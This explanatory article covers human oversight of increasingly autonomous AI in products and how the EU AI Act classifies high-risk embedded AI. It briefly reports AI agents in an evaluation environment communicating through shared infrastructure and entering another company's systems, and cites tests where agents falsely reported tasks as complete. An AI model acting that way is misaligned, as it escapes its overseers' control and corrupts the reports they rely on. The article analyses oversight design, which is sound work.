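# Human oversight of increasingly autonomous AI in products, and how the EU AI Act handles it

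## AI in products that acts with less supervision

Human oversight of AI means that a person watches an AI system and can step in when it goes wrong. This is fairly easy to arrange for a tool that someone consults and then puts away, but harder when the AI acts on its own inside a car, medical device, factory machine, home appliance or office software, often without anyone approving each step. The European Union's main law on this is the AI Act, a 2024 regulation that requires human oversight for some of these products but not others.

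### Four stages of autonomy

For lane keeping, a camera behind a car's windscreen films the road markings, and software uses the pictures to work out where the car is between them and where it is heading. The car's maker decides what the car then does with that information.

The least autonomous systems only advise. For example, when a car drifts towards the lane line, the steering wheel vibrates, and the driver corrects the course or ignores the warning.

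A maker can also have the system act only after the driver approves. This suits changing lanes better than correcting a drift, because a drifting car leaves no time to ask. In a lane change, the display shows that the left lane is free, and the car moves over only if the driver presses the indicator stalk.

Other systems act while a person supervises them. In a car, for example, the software steers continuously while the driver watches the road, ready to take the wheel. If the driver does nothing, the software keeps steering.

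Finally, the system may act alone. The software steers, and nobody in the car has to watch it. The passenger can read or sleep, or there may be no passenger.

The camera and much of the software could be the same in all four versions. The versions differ in autonomy, the degree to which the system acts without a person deciding or approving each action. The biggest step is from approving to watching, because the system then acts unless the person stops it, instead of waiting for approval. If a driver falls asleep before approving a lane change, the car stays in its lane, but a car that steers itself can change lanes while the driver sleeps.

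Engineers say a human is "in the loop" when the system cannot act until a person approves, and "on the loop" when the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. The overseer is the person in either position, whether an organisation assigns them to watch the system or they just end up doing it, as most drivers do.

A person can be on the loop without watching live. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, has a level for systems that decide automatically but whose decisions people can correct or override later. Its examples include spam filters, fraud detectors and automated lending decisions. If nobody can override the decision afterwards, the catalogue classifies the same product as "human-out-of-the-loop". A wrongly filtered email can be recovered from the junk folder, but a car's overseer has to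 act in the moment because a later override cannot undo the car leaving the road.

Scales of this kind are much older than today's AI products. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment, which Parasuraman and colleagues later refined. Regulators and carmakers both use the best-known descendant, SAE J3016, the engineering standard that defines the "levels" of driving automation.

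Lane-keeping software is also an example of embedded AI, meaning AI that works as part of a product or application rather than as a separate tool a person consults. The AI Act uses the word more narrowly. Recital 12, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, calls AI "embedded" only if it is physically integrated into a product, and "non-embedded" if it serves the product's functionality from outside, as software on a distant server might. The broader definition covers both kinds, as does the recital's notion of AI as a component of a product.

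### Autonomy, capability and ordinary automation

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that an AI agent's autonomy is separate from how capable it is. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal through many steps, using tools and acting on other software. The paper defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers have designed it to operate without user involvement, and grades it by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer.

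An agent can be given more autonomy without becoming more capable. In one example, the same agent, with the same model, tools and computer, is asked to help a user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. When the user acts as operator, the user plans the work and does the searching, while the agent suggests queries and summarises reports when asked. When the user acts as consultant, the agent plans the work and carries it out. The user can comment, pause the agent and ask for changes, but may be unable to take over the work directly.

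A maker can therefore let a mediocre system act with little supervision and closely supervise an excellent one. Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to carry out intended actions and which depends partly on the tools a system has. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day has low agency and high autonomy. An agent that has many tools but keeps checking with its user has high agency and low autonomy. Both matter for oversight, because an agent's tools largely determine how much damage an unsupervised mistake can do.

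Capability and autonomy tend to rise together, because a maker whose system improves has a reason to supervise it less. Feng and colleagues accept that capability may influence autonomy. But reducing supervision is still somebody's decision, so a law can sensibly address it. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which test how well an agent does a task, when they should measure how much involvement it requests from its user.

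Ordinary automation can act without supervision and still not be AI. A simple thermostat that turns on the heating below 19 degrees runs all winter without anyone approving its actions. Article 3 of the Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The thermostat doesn't make such inferences. Recital 12 excludes software that runs only on rules "defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". However, programs that reason from knowledge that experts have encoded by hand, like the early expert systems for medical diagnosis, can still count as AI.

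Under the European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), the phrase "varying levels of autonomy" in the AI Act's definition excludes only systems that work solely under full manual control. A program that produces a recommendation by itself from typed-in data is autonomous enough to qualify. A lane-departure warning and a driverless car therefore both meet this part of the definition, provided their software infers how to generate outputs from its inputs. The company building the system should still consider its level of autonomy when designing human oversight.

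### The argument for concern, and the argument against

The worry about embedded AI starts with its speed. A steering system that recomputes its path ten times a second makes 36,000 small decisions in an hour, and no driver can review each one. High volume creates the same problem in slower work. DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), a commentary from an American non-profit, describes an imaginary housing clerk who has forty minutes to check a computer's ranking of two hundred applicants, or twelve seconds for each. The same problem arises in any office where software produces decisions faster than staff can read them. In finance, a 2026 speech on the Bank for International Settlements website describes a system likely to move quickly towards AI agents that buy and sell for consumers and merchants and carry out trading strategies, "at scale and speed".

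Makers also have an incentive to remove human checks, because each request for approval takes up the customer's time and a product that needs less attention is easier to sell. Feng and colleagues note that developers still focus on automating tasks despite the known risks. They attribute this partly to benchmarks that score agents on finishing work unaided. The argument from incentives is weaker than the one about speed, because accidents also cost makers money through recalls, lawsuits and lost reputation. Makers probably have the strongest incentive to remove checks where the harm falls on someone other than the customer and is hard to trace back to the product.

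The last step is that errors reach people unnoticed when no one double-checks the system's decisions. If hiring software ranks an applicant too low, the applicant sees only a rejection and the employer sees only a shortlist, so the error is much harder to spot than a car swerving. The Commission says on its *AI Act* page that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision, so it can be hard to tell whether it treated someone unfairly.

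*Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI* (Fortunato, 2026) argues that each handover of a task to an AI agent can be rational, while together the handovers separate formal human authority from effective control. The paper starts from an episode in which about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI research environment found ways to communicate through shared infrastructure, and agents eventually entered the systems of another company, Hugging Face. This happened during cybersecurity evaluations, not in a product on sale, so it is only indirect evidence about cars or medical devices. However, the argument about handovers does not depend on this episode. A company can stop supervising a product without anyone deciding that it should, if each department drops one approval that seemed pointless.

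A serious objection to human oversight is that a reliable system can be safer without a person interfering. An airbag has to inflate within a few hundredths of a second of a crash, which leaves no time for the driver to approve it. The objection also applies to slower systems, because overseers sometimes miss errors or overrule the machine when it is right.

A little algebra shows when this matters. Suppose the system gets a share *e* of its decisions wrong. The overseer catches a share *c* of those errors, and wrongly overrules a share *f* of the good decisions. The share of bad outcomes with the overseer in place is

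*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

and the overseer does more good than harm only if *ec* is larger than (1 − *e*)*f*. Say the overseer catches half of all errors and spoils one good decision in a hundred. If the system gets 100 decisions in 1,000 wrong, the overseer cuts the bad outcomes to 59. If the system gets only 10 in 1,000 wrong, the same person, working just as carefully, raises them to about 15. The better the machine, the better its overseer has to be to earn the place.

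The objection seems right as far as it goes, and it rules out the simple position that more human involvement is always safer. But it requires a value of *e* measured in real use, which is often missing, and the maker who supplies the figure has an interest in a low one. The sum also treats all errors as equally bad. An overseer who spoils ten trivial decisions and prevents one death has done well, and so has one who stops a fault that would otherwise have been repeated in every copy of the product. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether anyone independent has measured the system's reliability and whether its mistakes can be undone, which will differ from product to product. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) cites research on trust and reliance for the claim that no single arrangement of human involvement suits every setting.

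### The advisers' statement and the AI Act

Two groups that advise the European Commission, the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors and an ethics panel called the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, issued a joint statement dated 16 November 2026. *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, published by the EU's Ethics Advice Mechanism, argues that traditional guard rails no longer suffice. The groups would let lower-risk applications move faster, but they want stronger testing, human oversight and effective safeguards for "high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult-to-reverse deployments". They also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies that build them, and to learn from incident reports and near misses. They ask the EU to enforce the AI Act and not to compromise existing legislation.

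DG Humana, drawing on the Commission's news page, reports that the groups also call for "meaningful human oversight", and that the Commission described a joint statement from the two as an unusual step. The statement is non-binding advice. The word "meaningful" implies that oversight can exist only on paper, as with the clerk and the twelve seconds. What a person must be able to see and do for oversight to be meaningful is a separate question. Because the advisers' list uses "or", it makes high autonomy a reason for stronger oversight even where a deployment is not otherwise high-risk, although the abstract sets no threshold for high autonomy.

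The AI Act sorts systems into four classes by the risk of what people use them for, not by how autonomous they are. The highest class consists of nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. Next come high-risk systems, which carry the heaviest duties, including human oversight, though those duties do not yet apply. The European Commission's examples include AI with a safety function in robot-assisted surgery and software that sorts CVs or scores exams. Limited-risk systems mainly carry transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with a machine. Everything else is minimal risk, which the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note on the law's timetable, marks as "not regulated". Exam-scoring software that only recommends a mark can therefore be high-risk, while a spam filter that acts alone will normally be minimal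 risk.

Most of the Act's duties fall on two parties, the provider and the deployer. The provider is the company or other body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer is the person or body that uses the system under its own authority, except in personal, non-professional activity. With CV-sorting software, the firm that sells it is the provider and the employer that uses it is the deployer. The exception for personal use matters for products because someone who runs a robot mower at home may be its only overseer, yet is neither a provider nor a deployer.

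## What makes human oversight meaningful

Human oversight is meaningful when the overseer can notice a problem and change the outcome. The AI Act uses the word "effective" for this, and researchers often use the two words interchangeably. Oversight by a housing clerk who has twelve seconds per applicant would be neither meaningful nor effective. Most cases are less obvious, and philosophers, data-protection lawyers and psychologists have tried to define more precisely what an overseer needs.

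### From autonomous weapons to tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced it in 2013, and diplomats soon took it up in United Nations talks on weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. The worry was that a state could satisfy a weaker rule, one requiring only a human in the loop, with a soldier who presses "fire" whenever a light comes on and exercises no judgment.

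The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven later proposed two conditions for meaningful control, tracking and tracing. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) explains both. A system tracks a reason if a change in that reason would change the system's behaviour. For example, a delivery robot tracks the presence of a child on the pavement if it stops for the child but would have driven on if the pavement had been empty. To meet the first condition, the system must track the relevant reasons of the relevant people. Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or operates the system understands what it can do and is in a position to bear moral responsibility for it.

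Neither condition requires anyone to watch the machine as it runs. An airbag can meet both, since it inflates only in a crash and its engineers understand why. Oversight is therefore only one way to keep a machine under meaningful control.

It is harder to settle which human reasons a system should respond to. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio distinguish reasons close to a single action, such as an intention to brake now, from more distant ones, such as plans and values. A self-driving car can brake, merge and give way faultlessly while ignoring its driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Herman Veluwenkamp adds that the reasons must be good ones, not just whatever motivates the user. On that view, a car that speeds because its owner is impatient responds to a human reason but is not under meaningful control.

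Tracking and tracing describe the whole arrangement of people and machines, so they are more useful for judging a design than for judging whether the person on duty can do the job. A car company may employ engineers who understand its software, and the driver may still not know when that software is about to fail.

### What data-protection law counts as human involvement

European data-protection law deals with the narrower question of whether a person or a computer took a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it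 must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

Europe's data-protection regulators reject a literal reading of "solely", which would let a company escape the rule by having an employee click "confirm". They expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies the computer's output without any real influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated.

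The EU's highest court, the CJEU, went further in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked the agency for her data, it disclosed her score and outlined its method, but it cited trade secrecy and would not say how it weighted each factor. It also argued that its customers made the lending decisions.

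The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision, because the score played a "determining role" in whether the bank lent. It worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, there would be a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would not have to explain the score and the bank generally lacks the information to do so. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the affected person invokes it. Scoring of this kind is therefore unlawful unless an exception covers it.

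A 2023 commentary in the legal blog Verfassungsblog points out that this result depends on the referring German court's factual finding that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judgment sets no percentage above which a recommendation becomes a decision. A high rate of agreement also doesn't prove that the human reviewer is idle, because a careful reviewer will approve nearly everything if the system is right 98 times in 100. Near-total agreement is a good reason to investigate, but better evidence would be whether the reviewer disagrees with the system when it is wrong.

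The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, has moved towards judging oversight by its results. It defines effective oversight as human involvement with "a tangible, positive impact on outcomes" (EDPS, 2025). A reviewer with full authority, all the files and plenty of time could meet the regulators' standard for human involvement and still fail this one by making decisions worse.

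Article 22 concerns decisions about people that use their personal data, so it fits credit and hiring software well. It fits steering systems and factory robots poorly, because they can injure someone without evaluating anything about them.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the view that oversight is mainly meant to reduce risk. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold. Each can fail while the other three hold, as the invented examples below show.

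The overseer needs causal power, meaning the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Suppose a remote attendant sees on video that a driverless shuttle is heading into a flooded underpass. The attendant is alert, wants to help and knows that the shuttle should stop, but lacks causal power because the console only shows video. Sterz and colleagues also exclude "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. An unattractive option, such as halting a whole production line, still counts.

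Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to recognise the risk and what would reduce it. A nurse may be able to pause an infusion pump with one touch and willing to do so at once if something looks wrong. But if the pump's sensor freezes and the display still shows a normal-looking dose, the nurse has no reason to act. An overseer can have epistemic access and still be unaware of much of how the system works.

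Self-control is the ability to choose a course of action and follow it through. A driver lacks it if they see a lorry stopped ahead of their self-steering car, know that the brake works and want to use it, but freeze. Overseers probably lose self-control more often through boredom. Sterz and colleagues describe a job overseeing autonomous vehicles that is so dull that a normal person cannot help letting their mind wander. An overseer whose mind wanders soon loses epistemic access too, so the conditions often fail together.

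The last condition is fitting intentions, which means the overseer wants to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other people's interests. For example, a recruiter might see why hiring software rejected an applicant, suspect a mistake and have the authority to reopen the file, but let the rejection stand because their bonus depends on the number of files closed.

These definitions contain vague words like "sufficient" and "fitting", which *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* defends by arguing that a factory robot and an admissions tool need different things. Effectiveness is a matter of degree, and the paper doesn't specify how much is enough, which leaves a gap for anyone who has to approve a product. The conditions are better for identifying bad oversight than for certifying good oversight, because clearly failing one condition is enough to reject an arrangement.

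According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions together make someone morally responsible for an outcome. A company therefore cannot fairly blame an overseer to whom it gave no working control or no useful information. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility for preventing harm without the means to prevent it.

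Some features of a job help with one condition and harm another. Having to account for each decision may make an overseer more attentive, but having to file a report after every override may lead them to let doubtful outputs through. A system's reliability can also weaken oversight. If the system is nearly always right, it is rational for the overseer to focus elsewhere, and this encourages automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. The AI Act's oversight rule names that bias, though Sterz and colleagues find little in the rule that corresponds directly to the overseer's intentions.

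Motivation is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear in a product's specifications. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan et al., 2025), specialists in psychology and computer science were asked to check an AI's marking of student tests. They had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They wanted a clearer role, more insight into how the AI reached its marks and a way to contribute something of their own.

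### Checking as signal detection

An overseer will still make mistakes even when all four conditions are met. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose analysing these mistakes with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise. Here the signal is an error by the AI. Intervening on a wrong output is a hit, and letting it through is a miss. Intervening on a right output is a false alarm, and leaving it alone is a correct rejection.

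Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong. A reviewer catches 60% of the wrong outputs and overturns 5% of the correct ones. The reviewer therefore catches 12 wrong outputs and misses 8, but also overturns 49 of the 980 correct ones. The maker then improves the system so that only 2 outputs in 1,000 are wrong, while the reviewer's two rates stay the same. The second column contains fractions because it gives averages.

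| Per 1,000 outputs | 20 wrong | 2 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught (hits) | 12 | 1.2 |
| Errors missed | 8 | 0.8 |
| Good outputs overturned (false alarms) | 49 | 49.9 |
| Share of interventions that are justified | 20% | 2% |

The reviewer is as skilled as before, but after the improvement only about 2% of interventions are justified. A reviewer who learned this might reasonably stop intervening, and would then miss the rare error that matters.

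With 20 errors, the reviewer overturns about four good outputs for each error caught, and with 2 errors, about 42. Even 42 could be acceptable if the error is a missed brain haemorrhage and a false alarm means a second look at the scan, but it would be too many for a spam filter.

The theory also separates two things that a simple success rate mixes up. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones, and response bias is how readily they intervene on a given amount of evidence. The usual measure of sensitivity is

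*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

where *z* converts a rate into a position on a bell curve. Someone guessing at random scores 0, and the reviewer in the example scores about 1.9. A more suspicious reviewer with the same score might catch 73% of the errors and overturn 10% of the good outputs. Telling staff to "be more careful" may only move them along this trade-off, while better information or training can improve sensitivity itself.

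How suspicious a reviewer should be depends on how common errors are and how much harm results from missing an error or intervening on a correct output. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, gives the formula for when to intervene. If both kinds of mistake matter equally, the reviewer in the example should intervene only when the evidence is at least 49 times more likely to come from a wrong output than from a right one. After the improvement, that ratio rises to 499. According to the paper, a test that counts only caught errors rewards suspicion, since a person who objects to everything catches every error. A fair test of an overseer therefore has to include outputs that look surprising but are correct.

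A real reviewer's detection and false-alarm rates would change as errors became rarer. In the labelling experiments in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people missed a larger share of targets and raised fewer false alarms as targets became less common. So the reviewer in the example would probably spoil fewer than 50 good outputs after the improvement, but would also catch less than 60% of the remaining errors.

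The method requires someone to know which outputs were wrong. That is feasible when a later operation can check the AI's reading of a medical scan. It is harder for fairness because, as Langer and colleagues note, somebody must first choose a standard of what is unfair. The method also suits separate outputs better than continuous control, where a driver may detect a steering error too late to prevent a crash.

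### Oversight before, during and after an action

The reviewer in the example checks outputs one at a time, but people can also oversee a system by setting its limits beforehand or studying its record afterwards. In a hospital example from Gaube and colleagues, a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient, while a developer follows results over weeks and retrains the system if its accuracy drifts. A compliance officer may use patient reports to require that retraining. The radiologist can protect the current patient but is less well placed than the developer to see a pattern that no single scan reveals.

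Baum and colleagues call oversight "reactive" when a person responds to what the system does, either at the time or afterwards. They argue that this is not enough for AI agents and that people also need "anticipatory" oversight, which sets the terms before the agent acts. Their example is an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence and handles dozens of items an hour, so approving each one would defeat the purpose of having it. Over a week, the agent declines several meetings, each for a reason that looks sensible. Most of the people it turns away are students, because they tend to ask at short notice, and the research leader would never have agreed to that pattern.

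Under anticipatory oversight, the research leader first writes down the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority and the considerations it should weigh, such as a commitment to mentoring students. The leader also sets the conditions under which the agent must stop and ask. The agent then works alone within those terms. Afterwards the leader reviews the whole week, notices the missing students and revises the instructions. The conditions for stopping bring back reactive oversight at points the leader chose in advance.

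This seems the most realistic approach for fast systems, but it has two weaknesses. Inspection finds a problem only after it has happened at least once, which may be tolerable for a declined meeting but not for a car crash. The approach also depends on the agent following its instructions and leaving a truthful record. Baum and colleagues cite tests in which agents reported tasks as complete when the underlying system showed that they were not. They argue that nobody should deploy a high-risk agent until it can be made to follow, reveal and update its terms reliably.

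A maker could also abuse the idea by calling a settings page human oversight. A user who has configured a product isn't overseeing it if nobody inspects the results and the system never pauses for human input.

### Questions to ask of any product

Gaube and colleagues turned their framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, filling it in revealed a risk that each of the two official overseers would leave a problem to the other. Langer, Lazar and Baum, in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe a choice between checklists, which are simple but may not work, and tests with real overseers, which are expensive. The questions below are also a checklist, so where an answer has been measured, it should count for more than the maker's assurance.

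- Who oversees the system? It may be a trained employee, or a customer who happens to be sitting in the car. If several people share the job, it should be clear which of them acts first.
- What do they see? They need signs that the system is failing, and not only its finished output. A display that looks the same whether the system is right or wrong gives them nothing to detect.
- How long do they have? The time between the first visible sign and the harm has to cover noticing, understanding and acting. An overseer who needs five seconds cannot prevent a crash that is four seconds away.
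- What can they change? They may be able to stop the system, correct it or reverse its decision, or they may only be able to report a fault. Stopping helps only if the system can reach a safe state, a condition in which it can stop or idle without creating new danger.
- What do they gain or lose by intervening? An employee may miss a target or have to justify the delay to a manager, while a driver may only lose a little convenience. If letting an error through costs the overseer nothing and stopping it costs an hour of paperwork, many errors will get through.

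## Which AI in products the AI Act treats as high-risk

The AI Act requires a product's maker to provide for human oversight only if the product's AI is high-risk. Article 6(1) sets the test for products, which has two conditions:

- The AI is a safety component of a product, or is itself a product, and one of the EU product laws in the Act's Annex I covers that product.
- That law requires a third-party conformity assessment, meaning that an independent body must check the product before it goes on sale.

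AI that meets both conditions is high-risk. However, most of the Act's duties apply directly only to products in Section A of Annex I. AI can also be high-risk because it is used for a task listed in Annex III, such as hiring.

Part of this test dates from July 2026, when the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) amended the Act. The most detailed guide to applying the test, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), predates that amendment and covers products from gas appliances to toys. According to *Issue 6 draft high-risk guidelines*, from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, the Commission published the draft on 19 May, took comments until 23 July and planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. No final version had appeared by early December. The Commission acknowledges in a companion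 chapter, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### The product laws in Annex I

Annex I lists laws that cover products including machinery, toys, lifts, radio equipment, pressure equipment, gas appliances, medical devices, cars and aircraft. The list is exhaustive, so AI in a product that none of these laws covers cannot become high-risk through Article 6(1). Household products have no general exemption. The Commission would apply the same test to AI that isn't in the product when the customer buys it but is supplied through a software update, an add-on or a remote service.

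AI is a regulated product in its own right when a company sells it separately, it has its own purpose and one of the listed laws covers it directly, as medical-device law covers some diagnostic software. Such AI can be high-risk without being a safety component, but only if the law requires an independent check. Most AI in everyday products is a component, so its classification depends on what counts as a safety component.

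### Safety functions and dangerous failures

Under Article 3(14), a component is a safety component if it fulfils a safety function or if its failure or malfunction endangers "the health and safety of persons or property". The Omnibus added a definition of a safety function, under which the component's intended purpose must be to prevent or mitigate such risks.

The provider determines an AI system's intended purpose and describes it in the instructions, technical documentation and sales material. A camera system that spots a person inside an industrial robot's cell and stops the robot has a safety function, because its purpose is to prevent injuries. If purpose were all that mattered, a provider could avoid the Act's duties by describing a system as a convenience feature.

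The dangerous-failure criterion is harder to avoid by relabelling because it depends on the product's design and on what would happen if the AI went wrong. The main evidence is therefore the system's architecture and an analysis of how it can fail. The Commission interprets failure broadly to include wrong or late outputs, loss of function and gradual drift in performance. The danger has to be more than theoretical. Purely financial loss, reputational damage and inconvenience don't count, but harm to health includes psychological trauma that significantly affects someone's ability to carry out ordinary activities.

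The Omnibus also added paragraphs 1a and 1b to Article 6, which have to be read together. Under paragraph 1a, AI is not a safety component if it is used only for "non-safety related aspects" of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Alone, this could exempt a very wide range of products, since a maker can describe almost any embedded AI as automation. Under paragraph 1b, however, AI is a safety component if its failure "would endanger health and safety", even if paragraph 1a would otherwise exclude it. A system that automates home heating therefore falls outside the definition if a fault would at worst leave a room cold, but not if a fault would put someone in danger.

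The European Parliament's summary of the text, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), presents the new definition as targeted. The definition probably doesn't narrow the law much, because the Commission's draft, published two months before the Omnibus, already excluded optimisation, automation and comfort functions unless their failure was dangerous. The Omnibus mostly turned that interpretation into law, which gives makers more certainty but few new exemptions.

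The new wording leaves unclear how to treat AI whose failure would endanger only property. Paragraph 1b mentions health and safety but not property, which Article 3(14) does cover. Suppose a fault in an AI-controlled garden watering valve could flood an empty cellar. The maker could argue that paragraph 1a exempts the valve because it only automates a chore, and that paragraph 1b doesn't change this because the flood would endanger nobody. A regulator could reply that a function capable of wrecking a building isn't "non-safety related".

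Paragraph 1b also refers to failures that "would" endanger people, whereas the Commission's draft uses "could". A strict reading might exempt products whose faults are dangerous only in some circumstances, such as when a child is nearby. Courts seem unlikely to accept this reading, because the Omnibus's own recital on the definition refers to AI that "could have an adverse impact" on health and safety.

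### Gas burners, lift doors and toys

The Commission compares two AI systems that save energy in the home. One adjusts the combustion in a gas appliance. It has no safety function, but it is still a safety component if a fault in it could lead to carbon monoxide, a fire or an explosion. The other learns a household's habits and schedules the heating around them. It isn't a safety component, because a failure would only make the house uncomfortable or the bill high.

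Whether the AI in the gas appliance meets the definition depends on the appliance's design. If a separate, conventional mechanism reliably cut off the gas whenever combustion became dangerous, a fault in the AI might no longer endanger anyone, and the AI might then fall outside the definition. This gives makers a useful incentive to add a simple safeguard of this kind, although they would have to show that it works.

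AI that times a lift's doors and detects obstacles can also be a safety component, because a fault could close the doors on a passenger. This holds even though the maker may intend it only to keep the lift running efficiently. Lane assistance in a car can count for the same reason, even if the maker markets it as a comfort feature. In farming, AI that decides where to spray chemicals could be a safety component because it might not account for people nearby, while AI that forecasts crop yields normally isn't one.

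The draft uses a connected toy that recommends music as its example of a harmless toy. The toy has no safety function, and a bad recommendation doesn't endanger a child. A toy that holds long conversations with a child would be a harder case, because the Commission counts serious psychological trauma as harm to health. Its maker would have to consider what the toy might say to a distressed child, as well as whether its battery could overheat.

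### When the law requires an independent check

Under Article 6(1), AI used as a safety component of a product is high-risk only if the product must also undergo a third-party conformity assessment. Existing product law determines which products need one.

Many of those laws draw on a common set of eight main procedures, called Modules A to H. Under Module A, manufacturers check their own products, which suits simple, low-risk designs. The other modules, alone or in combination, involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. For example, a notified body must examine the design of a gas appliance, so an AI combustion optimiser that is a safety component of the appliance is high-risk.

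Some laws, including the one on toys, let certain manufacturers check the product themselves instead of using a notified body if they follow harmonised standards, the official European technical standards that bring a presumption of compliance. According to the Commission, checking the product this way does not take the AI out of the high-risk class, because manufacturers could otherwise choose their own risk classification.

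These makers still have a choice of procedure when their products are classified as high-risk. The amended Article 43(3), reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets them check their own products, but only if they also apply standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. That option isn't yet practical. According to the European Parliament's research note on the Act's timetable, only one harmonised standard had appeared by October 2026, and it concerns quality management.

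### Why most smart home devices fall outside

The Commission expects most AI in thermostats, washing machines, air purifiers, refrigerators and televisions to fall outside the definition of a safety component. These systems provide comfort or save energy, and their faults usually lead to discomfort, poor suggestions or higher bills.

The Commission's main example is a smart thermostat that learns a household's routine and sets the temperature. The AI would be a safety component only if its maker gave it a safety purpose or if a fault could endanger someone, perhaps by turning off a frail person's heating during a cold spell. The Commission also mentions smart door locks and child locks on appliances as possible exceptions, depending on their design and on whether children or vulnerable people are likely to use them.

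Even these exceptions may not be high-risk. Many connected devices fall under the EU's Radio Equipment Directive, which lets manufacturers assess safety themselves without using a notified body or following harmonised standards. Some devices may need an independent check for another reason, such as radio interference that doesn't affect health or safety. Under new paragraph 1c of Article 6, such a check doesn't count towards classifying the AI as high-risk.

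A smart lock's AI would be a safety component if its failure could trap a family during a fire. But if the Radio Equipment Directive is the only Annex I law that covers the lock, the maker doesn't need an independent safety check, so the AI is apparently not high-risk. The draft doesn't analyse this combination for locks. If this reading is correct, Article 6(1) can miss a dangerous product because an older law lets manufacturers check it themselves.

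The AI Act's oversight duty doesn't apply to home devices outside the high-risk class, even if they run for years without anyone approving their actions. Ordinary safety and consumer law still applies.

### Why autonomy alone doesn't make AI high-risk

A refrigerator's AI system that plans a family's meals, orders the food and pays for it without asking is highly autonomous but not high-risk. A serious mistake might leave the family with a large bill and food they don't need, but financial loss and inconvenience don't count as danger. AI that controlled the cooling could be high-risk, because it might let food become unsafe.

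An AI system might read the sensors on a lift's brake and tell a technician when the lining is worn. It cannot move or stop the lift, and the technician decides what to do. The system is still high-risk, because the Commission treats detecting wear in safety-related parts as a safety function and lifts need an independent check. Its maker will have to provide for human oversight once the rules apply.

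| AI system | Acts without approval? | Could a fault endanger someone? | Independent safety check required? | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-ordering refrigerator | Yes | No | No | No |
| Smart lock covered only by radio-equipment law | Yes | Yes | No | Apparently not |
| Gas combustion optimiser | Yes | In some designs | Yes | In those designs |
| Lift brake monitor | No, it only advises | Yes, if it misses wear | Yes | Yes |

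The AI Act classifies AI in products as high-risk based on danger and existing product law, not on how autonomous the AI is. There is a good case for this approach, because a rule for all highly autonomous devices would cover millions of harmless thermostats and miss a brake monitor, which has little autonomy but can endanger people if it fails. Legislators would also have to decide how much autonomy counts as high.

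Article 6(1) doesn't cover damage that autonomous products can do without endangering anyone physically or mentally, such as making hundreds of small unwanted purchases or gradually disclosing private information. Consumer and data-protection law address some of this damage, but they mostly don't require makers to design products so that a person can supervise them.

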